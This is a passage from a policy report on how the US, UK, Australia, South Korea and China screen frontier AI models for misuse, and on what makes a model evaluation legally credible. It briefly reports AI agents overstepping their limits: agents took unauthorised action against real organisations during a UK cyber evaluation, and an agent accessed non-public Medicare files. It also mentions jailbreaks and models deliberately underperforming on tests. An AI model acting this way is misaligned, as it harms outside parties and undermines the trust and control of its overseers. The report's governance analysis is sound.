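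Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said officials had described the jailbreak only orally. A report it believed to be the basis of the directive showed, it said, a narrow technique that revealed a few minor software flaws, all already known. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that security teams used such abilities every day. It doubted that any company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that withdrawing every model with this kind of weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

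Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the suspension affected its best models. But other people could check its claim about GPT-5.5 by giving both models the same task.

The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to named organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5 remained unavailable.

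Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on both models after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls had lasted 18 days.

### The standard that was missing

At the time of the Fable 5 dispute, no federal rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before a developer must withdraw its model. Anthropic considered a narrow jailbreak an ordinary defect and thought only one that opened up most of the model's dangerous abilities would justify a withdrawal. The government never published its own rule, so nobody could tell whether it disagreed with this distinction or thought the jailbreak was broader than Anthropic claimed.

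An agreed standard would also have needed a baseline for judging added danger. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added little because people could get the same help from GPT-5.5. That argument would fail under California's SB 53, which doesn't let developers discount what a rival's model already offers. Anthropic could not know whether the comparison counted under the export directive.

Finally, there was no agreed procedure. A standard could have required the government to give Anthropic the evidence in writing, allowed an independent evaluator to reproduce the jailbreak, and specified what Anthropic had to fix to get its models back. The next developer cannot tell from Lutnick's phrase "appropriate safeguards" which safeguards would qualify.

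The benchmark in the executive order would not have filled this gap, even if the agencies had finished it by June, because it measures a model's hacking ability and the dispute over Fable 5 was about its safeguards. Anthropic already treated the underlying model as dangerous enough to need special filters.

There is a case for what the government did. Officials had received a warning about a widely available model and could not be sure how far the jailbreak went. Anthropic ran the model on its own servers, so it could switch the model off during the investigation and restore it later. Waiting for an agreed standard could have left attackers with access for weeks. This argument supports a short emergency suspension more strongly than a suspension without a detailed explanation, and it would not apply to an open-weight model.

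In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. These controls usually apply to goods, software or technical information that crosses a border. Anthropic's model stayed in the United States while foreign customers used it over the internet, and Reddie considers it unsettled whether that is an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations give the Commerce Department considerable flexibility, so the directive may have been lawful. But Congress designed those powers to control who receives a technology, and they include no test of whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

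The directive also came during a wider conflict between the government and Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a government designation against the company, while an appeals court upheld another. This doesn't prove that the conflict influenced the decision on Fable 5, but if the government had applied a published standard, outsiders could have checked whether it treated Anthropic like any other developer.

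The case may also have made voluntary testing less attractive. Anthropic had invited the government to test its safeguards before launch, but the suspension still came three days later.

### The September Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, the administration turned to the companies for a wider set of promises. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

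- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

The Accord covers more kinds of misuse than the June order, but none of these layers involves a government test or sets a condition for release. The Accord's promises are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", and the text suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn them into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since competitors would be agreeing on how to develop their products.

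On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The Force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027.

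Its leaders have suggested that the government should do more than collect promises. Clayton said the Force was considering a duty to report incidents, according to MeriTalk. In an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said that developers must test their products before release and that the government should be able to verify their safety claims independently. As one option, he discussed having auditors report to company boards while officials kept the power to check and enforce compliance. He opposed a general slowdown in AI development because other countries would continue.

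On 3 December officials met the companies and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce by that date how they will introduce internal controls, including ones that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

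The companies may therefore have to hire auditors a month before setting their own standards for the audits. Starting early could still be useful if the auditors help draft precise standards. The timetable is also faster than the one for Illinois's compulsory audits. However, Illinois can enforce its law, while the Accord has no penalty for missing a deadline. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the government has not specified which agency will judge compliance or what would count as failure.

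### Do developers now need approval in practice?

The AI newsletter Transformer suggested in December that AI models already need federal approval before release in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described a bill in Congress that would require such approval as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". They made the remark in passing and gave no evidence for it.

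Some evidence does support them. On 26 June, the day Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 for selected users, OpenAI announced that only customers the administration approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a limit it had accepted at the administration's request. OpenAI said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

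In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the latest frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the early users themselves. The report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

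Both accounts could be true. The government can influence who gets a model early without deciding whether the company may release it to everyone later, and the June order provides for officials and developers to choose trusted partners together. But the difference is small for a company whose first customers are all trusted partners, because it has no early release if officials reject every name on its list.

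The evidence from later in the year is weaker. OpenAI submitted Astra for government review before releasing it in September, but Altman did not describe the review as permission. According to OpenAI's published account of the decision, final approval came from the company's own leaders. This is consistent with a voluntary review, but it doesn't show what would have happened if officials had objected.

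According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Michael has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato argues that the administration has promised not to vet releases but can still, in practice, block models or pull them from the market. It worries that a future administration could use the same power against a company whose models it considered politically biased. In June, Ropes & Gray had warned of a milder version of this problem, in which companies that stayed out of the voluntary framework might face informal pressure.

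Transformer's description is therefore too strong. Developers have no legal duty to seek approval, and the evidence does not show that every frontier release has needed approval in practice. But the government has shown that it can stop a model after launch and limit who receives one beforehand. A company that ignored officials' objections to releasing a model with strong hacking abilities would be taking a serious commercial risk.

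A formal licensing system would give the government more power by requiring developers to apply for every covered model. It would also reduce the government's power in some ways, because developers could learn in advance what evidence they needed, and a law could entitle them to reasons for a refusal and a right to appeal. Currently, a developer can release its model without asking for permission, but cannot know in advance what would lead the government to withdraw it.

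## What do the United Kingdom, Australia, South Korea and China ask for?

Of these four countries, only China requires companies to go through a government procedure before offering a new model to the public, and that procedure mainly concerns the content of the model's answers. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess the risks themselves and report the results. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would make independent evaluation compulsory but has not yet published a bill.

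### United Kingdom: testing by agreement

No British law requires a developer to assess a model for misuse before releasing it. UK AISI tests new models under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release or that anything will be done when the institute and the company disagree about its safety.

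UK AISI tests whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and how strong its safeguards are. If it finds a problem, it tells the developer, which usually tries to fix it and reports back. The developer then decides whether the fix is good enough for release. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in spring 2026 the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. By then, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

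Companies have reasons to cooperate with UK AISI. It has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. UK AISI also published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview just six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it was the only government body outside the United States with access to it.

That access depended on the US government as well as on the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. However, UK AISI had written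 in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A law could require testing before a model is sold in Britain, but it would not remove this dependence. If the US government told an American company not to hand over a model, the company would have to stay out of the British market or defy its own government.

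UK AISI is not asking for such a law. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which it published on the day of Narayan's announcement, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The post follows a promise by the prime minister to work towards standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, especially since some risks now appear while a model is still in development. It wants to work out best practice with developers and others, which could later inform formal technical standards. Companies would not be legally required to follow the resulting practices, although Parliament could refer to them in a later law.

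(The post also lists among its partners a US body called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.)

In his speech, Narayan told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, and he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). The planned legislation is narrower. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on identifying, reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she adds that the reporting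 duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that an AI system attacks. The amendments as described would not require anyone to screen a model for misuse.

The Commons committee wants to go much further. It lists ten things missing from British policy, including agreed risk thresholds, evidence of safety before release, a legal right to obtain models for testing, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, and notes that Chinese developers in particular are publishing more open-weight models. But the committee can only recommend changes, and it acknowledges that most advanced models come from American and Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction.

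Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want UK AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms grow, for example by setting requirements that a national accreditation body could use to certify them. This would make the institute more useful when it has no new model to test, but it would not give those firms the right to test one either.

Government testing also carries risks. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an incident report about a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A later post identifies the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5. A law that required more government testing would also have to require secure places to do it.

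### Australia: a promise of compulsory evaluation

Australia's plans began with an incident rather than a worrying test result. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

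On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
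- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments. This would go further than California's law, which does not require outside evaluators, and the UK's voluntary agreements.

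The announced duty to "allow" evaluation leaves open the most important questions for misuse screening, including whether evaluation must happen before release and which dangers it must cover. The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", but it has set no threshold for which models qualify and given no start date. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that ministers were still writing the legislation in November.

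It is also unclear what would happen after a bad evaluation result. In a statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the ministers promise "significant penalties" for companies that fail to meet their obligations. A company that allowed an evaluation would have met that duty even if the evaluation showed that its model could help make a weapon. Whether it could still release the model would depend on how strictly the law defines the separate duty to manage serious risks.

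The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. One was to consider a new criminal offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. If this became law, a careful assessment before release could help a company defend itself. But the proposal concerns the model's own conduct, so it might not apply when a person uses the model to commit a crime.

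According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee's final report has since envisaged evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. The committee also recommends that regulators should not be able to penalise a company using certain incident information it had to disclose, although they could still investigate independently. This could encourage companies to report problems early. The committee's 46 recommendations don't bind the government.

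### South Korea: self-assessment by law

South Korea already has a binding law, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust (the AI Basic Act), which took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system whose training exceeded a set amount of computation. Companies must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

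The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, so this duty would not apply to the imaginary model Heron either.

The developer carries out the assessment itself. Since Article 32 covers a system's whole life, the work should begin before release, but the article doesn't require the ministry's approval before release. It covers risks in general and, unlike the EU's Code of Practice, doesn't name weapons or cyberattacks. A Korean assessment could therefore include thorough misuse screening, but the article doesn't guarantee it.

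A bad result does not automatically block a release either. If a company breaks the law, the ministry can order it to stop or correct the violation, and if it disobeys, it faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The fine matters much less than the order to a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

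### China: approval for content, guidance for dangerous capabilities

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since 15 August 2023 to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes public chatbots, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the process with its provincial offices. A provider that fails to complete it cannot lawfully offer the service to the public, so a bad result has more direct consequences in China than in the other three countries.

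China's assessment differs from the misuse screening that Western developers describe. In 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee set out technical requirements for the assessment, and these have since become the basis of a national standard. The requirements list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or promoting terrorism. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

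In China, the provider, or a testing firm it hires, needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The EU and California set no numerical passing score. China's test uses ordinary prompts, so it does not measure what a model could do for someone who got round its refusals. A model with expert knowledge of dangerous biology could pass if it reliably refused the questions in the test.

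China addresses dangerous capabilities mainly in voluntary guidance. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same standards committee published in September 2025, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also covers cyberattacks and loss of human control. It recommends ways to manage these risks but does not require companies to pass a test for them before release. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, has thresholds closer to those in Western company policies, but it is not a government rule.

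This gap matters outside China too. UK AISI found in 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The 2023 measures regulate services for people in mainland China, so they offer people elsewhere little protection if someone downloads and misuses such a model.

### What the testing institutes have agreed

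The UK, Australia and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but China does not. The network's ten members also include the United States and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, a renewed focus on measurement and the UK's role as coordinator.

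Members have tested models together to compare their methods. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* covers one exercise on testing models in different languages and one on testing AI agents. The agent exercise, in 2025, included fraud and cybersecurity threats.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to decide in advance exactly what they want to measure, then check that the benchmark measures it and that the best models don't already score close to the maximum. It also advises them to consider whether a model saw the questions in training, and to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a sample of answers.

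The guidance also addresses why two institutes might get different results from the same model. Evaluators should score answers consistently, but they may need different prompts to bring out each model's full ability. The network therefore asks them to record each change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the result.

The guidance is useful but limited to automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out safeguard tests, agentic tasks, expert assessments and human uplift studies. Of the five main methods of misuse screening, it covers only question benchmarks. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous. The network plans to work on agentic capabilities next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and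 open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Does any country accept another's results?

None of the four countries has announced a rule that lets another government's test satisfy its own requirements. Their agreements concern cooperation. In May 2026, for example, the UK and Australian institutes agreed to share information on frontier capabilities, exchange research findings and develop best practice together, but neither government promised to act on the other's findings (*UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, press release from DSIT, the British technology department).

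One reason is that these countries currently have few requirements that a foreign test result could satisfy. The UK has no compulsory test, and Australia has not yet created one. South Korea asks for the developer's own assessment, and China's content rules reflect its political system. Secrecy is another obstacle. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive weapons and cyber questions, as well as details of jailbreaks. Withholding these is sensible, but it means a regulator elsewhere could not repeat the test from the published report.

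Governments can avoid some of these problems by testing together. UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. But the White House's request in September showed that even a close partner may insist on finishing its own review first.

The Australian committee has come closest to proposing recognition of foreign tests. It suggests that companies training models overseas could meet Australia's requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. Companies would then not have to repeat tests in every country, and a small institute would not have to test every model itself. Australia would still have to decide which foreign tests to accept, how much access the testers must have had, and what to do if two institutes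 disagreed. It would also need a plan for models that its partners cannot obtain. In September, for instance, UK AISI could not have supplied a result for Mythos 5.1.

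## What standards would an assessment have to meet to carry legal weight?

An assessment carries legal weight if a regulator or court can base a decision on it, such as restricting a model or fining its developer. The regulator or court must be able to check how the testers got their result, and another competent team following the same rules should usually get a similar one. No law yet sets out all the requirements. Several voluntary texts cover some of them, and together they supply criteria for the threshold, the test, the people who run it and the report they write.

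### The texts and their status

The most detailed standards are in Appendix 3 to the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A signatory that ignored Appendix 3 would therefore weaken its claim to comply with the Act.

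In the United States, NIST has written two relevant drafts. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is the second public draft of voluntary guidelines on misuse. It rests partly on the Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in the month the draft came out, and NIST appears never to have finished it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers only automated benchmarks and acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

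The remaining texts come from industry and researchers, and none is binding. The Frontier Model Forum's reports describe what its member companies do. STREAM, which researchers proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations.

A voluntary text can gain legal force indirectly. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" (quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, 2025). The law also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. NIST never finished AI 800-1, but if a company wrote in its framework that it follows the document, California could enforce it.

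### A threshold fixed in advance

A developer that sees the test score before choosing the threshold can set the threshold just above it. The Frontier Model Forum describes company frameworks as specifying dangerous capabilities in advance. But a threshold such as "significantly help" a novice still leaves much to decide afterwards, because people can disagree about what counts as significant.

The August 2025 version of METR's example framework, written for an imaginary developer, sets a more exact threshold for automated cyberattacks. A model reaches it by solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR doesn't present this threshold as its own recommendation, but a reviewer could compare a test result with it directly if the developer had also specified which challenges to use and how many attempts to allow.

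A reviewer would need to see when the developer set the threshold, as well as which threshold applied at release, because companies can revise their frameworks between models. The reviewer should also ask how the developer arrived at the number. One of OpenAI's biology thresholds for GPT-6 Astra was the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which is close to the third-best score, so replacing one expert could have changed the threshold noticeably.

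Fixing a threshold in advance prevents a company from moving it later, but the EU Code lets companies choose their own thresholds, so a company can still set one too high.

### A test that represents the feared harm

Testers can rarely measure the harm itself, because nobody should build a weapon to find out whether a model helps. They use a substitute task instead, and the result is useful only if the substitute resembles the real task in relevant ways. The Code calls this external validity and suggests that companies demonstrate it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

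The NIST draft on misuse describes five ways in which a test can relate to the feared harm:

- The test closely matches the misuse, as in an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system.
- It is a safe version of the misuse that requires the same skills, such as making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one.
- It covers one step of a longer process.
- It requires similar skills, in the opinion of experts.
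- It is clearly easier than the misuse.

The conclusion a test supports depends on how its task relates to a real attack. If the task is clearly easier than the attack, failing it can rule out the ability to carry out the attack, but a model that passes may still be unable to do so. A successful break-in to a real system is direct evidence of danger, but a failure may only mean that the target was unusually secure. A law that attached the same consequences to every "pass" or "fail" would overlook these differences.

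A reviewer could start checking a test by reading what NIST calls a threat profile, which the developer should write before training the model. The profile describes the possible attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks where the model could help, and the harm that could follow. The reviewer can then see which tasks the tests covered and ask outside specialists whether an "easier" task is in fact easier. For biological and chemical weapons, the reviewer may need the government's help because some of the relevant information is secret.

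If a developer relies on safeguards, its tests have to resemble a real attempt to get past them. Appendix 3 calls for companies to test their safeguards against jailbreaks or retraining. The more the release decision depends on the safeguards, the more in-depth this testing should be. The NIST draft recommends comparing the red team's skills, resources and time with those of a plausible attacker. If the red team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or breaking the task into smaller parts.

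### Strong elicitation

Under the European Commission's Appendix 3, testers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to bring out a model's abilities and to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Their efforts must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, and must also match how people are expected to use the model, including the tools it will have. NIST's draft is more flexible and asks the developer, if attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, to account for this gap when interpreting the result.

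Neither text specifies how much effort is enough. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company could copy its competitors' usual methods and still fall short. The definition lets a regulator demand more, but a company cannot easily tell beforehand whether it has complied.

A reviewer can still look for signs of weak elicitation. One is a score that is still rising when the model reaches its compute limit, as Claude Mythos Preview's was on UK AISI's simulated network. Such a score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. The reviewer can also read transcripts of failed attempts to see whether the model lacked the ability, refused, or had a broken tool. Appendix 3 requires companies to fund this kind of checking. A more demanding check is to give a second team a few days to beat the original score, since an easy improvement would show that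 the first team didn't try hard enough.

Published reports rarely contain enough information to check whether a developer elicited a model's full capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the disclosures of eight developers with Appendix 3's requirements on elicitation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts in some CBRN tests. These details show which techniques Anthropic used, but not whether further effort would have raised the scores.

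Strong elicitation can also conflict with fair comparison. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a cybersecurity site, describes the AI 800-2 draft as favouring fixed budgets and gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example. A fixed budget stops one model from beating another just by using more computation. But UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its simulated network, and a model that needed most of them would look harmless under the smaller budget. A regulator should fix the budget if it wants to rank models, but if it wants to know what an attacker could achieve, it should let testers raise the budget until the scores stop improving.

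### Statistical precision

A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers have to estimate how often it succeeds. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, tries a simulated attack ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. The testers can then be 95% confident only that Heron's success rate is below about 26%.

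With 300 failures in 300 attempts, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1%. For large samples, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone who can make 300 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Results between the extremes are also imprecise. Mythos Preview's first result on UK AISI's network, three successes in ten attempts, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a two-sided 95% confidence interval). The chance of three or more successes would be only 2.5% if the true rate were at the lower limit, as would the chance of three or fewer if it were at the upper limit.

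The number of attempts matters when a law or policy sets a numerical threshold. If the threshold were a 50% success rate, the level in METR's example, a regulator that cleared every model with three or fewer successes in ten attempts would clear about 17% of models whose true rate was 50%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval narrows to between 21% and 40%, which excludes 50%.

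Small samples can also hide real uplift. Suppose ten of 20 volunteers complete a laboratory task with Heron, and five of 20 complete it without. The success rate is twice as high with Heron, but if Heron made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 19% of such trials. The difference would not be statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, but that wouldn't show that Heron doesn't help. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the trial was large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter.

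Testers who want to draw conclusions beyond the tasks they used face a further difficulty, because a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from its accuracy on similar questions in general (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Repeating the same ten questions a thousand times gives a very precise measure of accuracy on those ten, but little information about accuracy on others like them. In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that can account for differences in the difficulty of questions. NIST tried this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing simpler methods. According to Jamison, however, the approach depends on choosing the statistical model correctly.

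The EU Code mentions adequate sample sizes, statistical significance and statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) as ways to show that a test is sound, but it sets no minimum number of attempts or confidence level. A law that relied on test results would need to set both, or require developers to justify their own choices before testing.

More attempts don't fix weak elicitation, because they reduce only random error. If a model fails 300 times because it lacks a necessary tool, the 1% limit applies only to the model without that tool, and an attacker may supply the tool. In Astra's 60-question test of practical biology, the random error was roughly 12 percentage points either way, while how refusals were treated changed the score by almost 27 points. If OpenAI had asked 6,000 similar questions, the random error would have shrunk to about one point, but the refusals would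 still have hidden what the model might know.

### Reproducibility

A result is reproducible if others get consistent answers using the same data, code and conditions. According to the European Commission's text, a company can show this through peer review, through successful repetition by an independent group, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the test data, code and methods. Under the NIST draft, developers should describe each evaluation, including its prompts and settings, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

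Publishing the questions in full would make this easy, but it could help attackers and let developers train future models on them. A regulator could instead keep the questions private and run the test itself. NIST began a similar programme in July 2026, although it tests models on subjects such as genomics and public safety rather than misuse. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that outside groups supply the questions and NIST keeps them separate from the models' training data.

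The reviewer also needs the version of the model that was tested. UK AISI's results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview show how quickly this can become a problem. The records the Code requires companies to keep don't include a working copy of the tested model. If the company deletes that version, a court could read how the test worked but not rerun it.

### Competence and independence

Appendix 3 requires testing teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. It mentions three signs of competence: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a published and respected evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. A reviewer can easily check these credentials, but they don't show that a team can bring out a model's full capabilities. The NIST draft comes closer to testing for that skill by recommending that developers choose red teams for their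 ability to succeed at the task. An evaluator's record of finding weaknesses that others missed would be useful evidence.

An evaluator also needs to be free to report unwelcome results. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It doesn't specify whether ordinary fees create financial dependence. A large testing company could probably manage without one developer's business, but a small one that earns most of its income from that developer could not. A reviewer would therefore need to see the contract, and to know what share of the evaluator's income comes from the developer and whether the developer can edit or block the report.

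The European Commission's Code normally requires signatories to use independent evaluators in addition to their own testers. It makes exceptions for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, and for companies that search early but still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that can't appoint one must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model.

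The second exception is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it allows an assessment with no independent check to satisfy the Code. A regulator that needs independent evidence would have to get it another way. Industry guidance is weaker still. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments may help confirm a developer's safety claims and add independence "in appropriate contexts", and treats them as a complement to the company's own work.

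### Access and time

A qualified, independent team can still produce a weak assessment if the developer gives it only the public version of the model and a few days. Appendix 3 requires that internal and external testers have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should see the model's written reasoning and internal calculations. They also need relevant information about its training and earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can fix errors. The developer may not store or analyse outside evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

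The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, so a company can argue that a shorter period was enough for a simple or familiar test. The US executive order of June 2026 lets the government have a model for up to 30 calendar days, or roughly 21 business days. A federal review would therefore need almost all of that time to match the Code's example.

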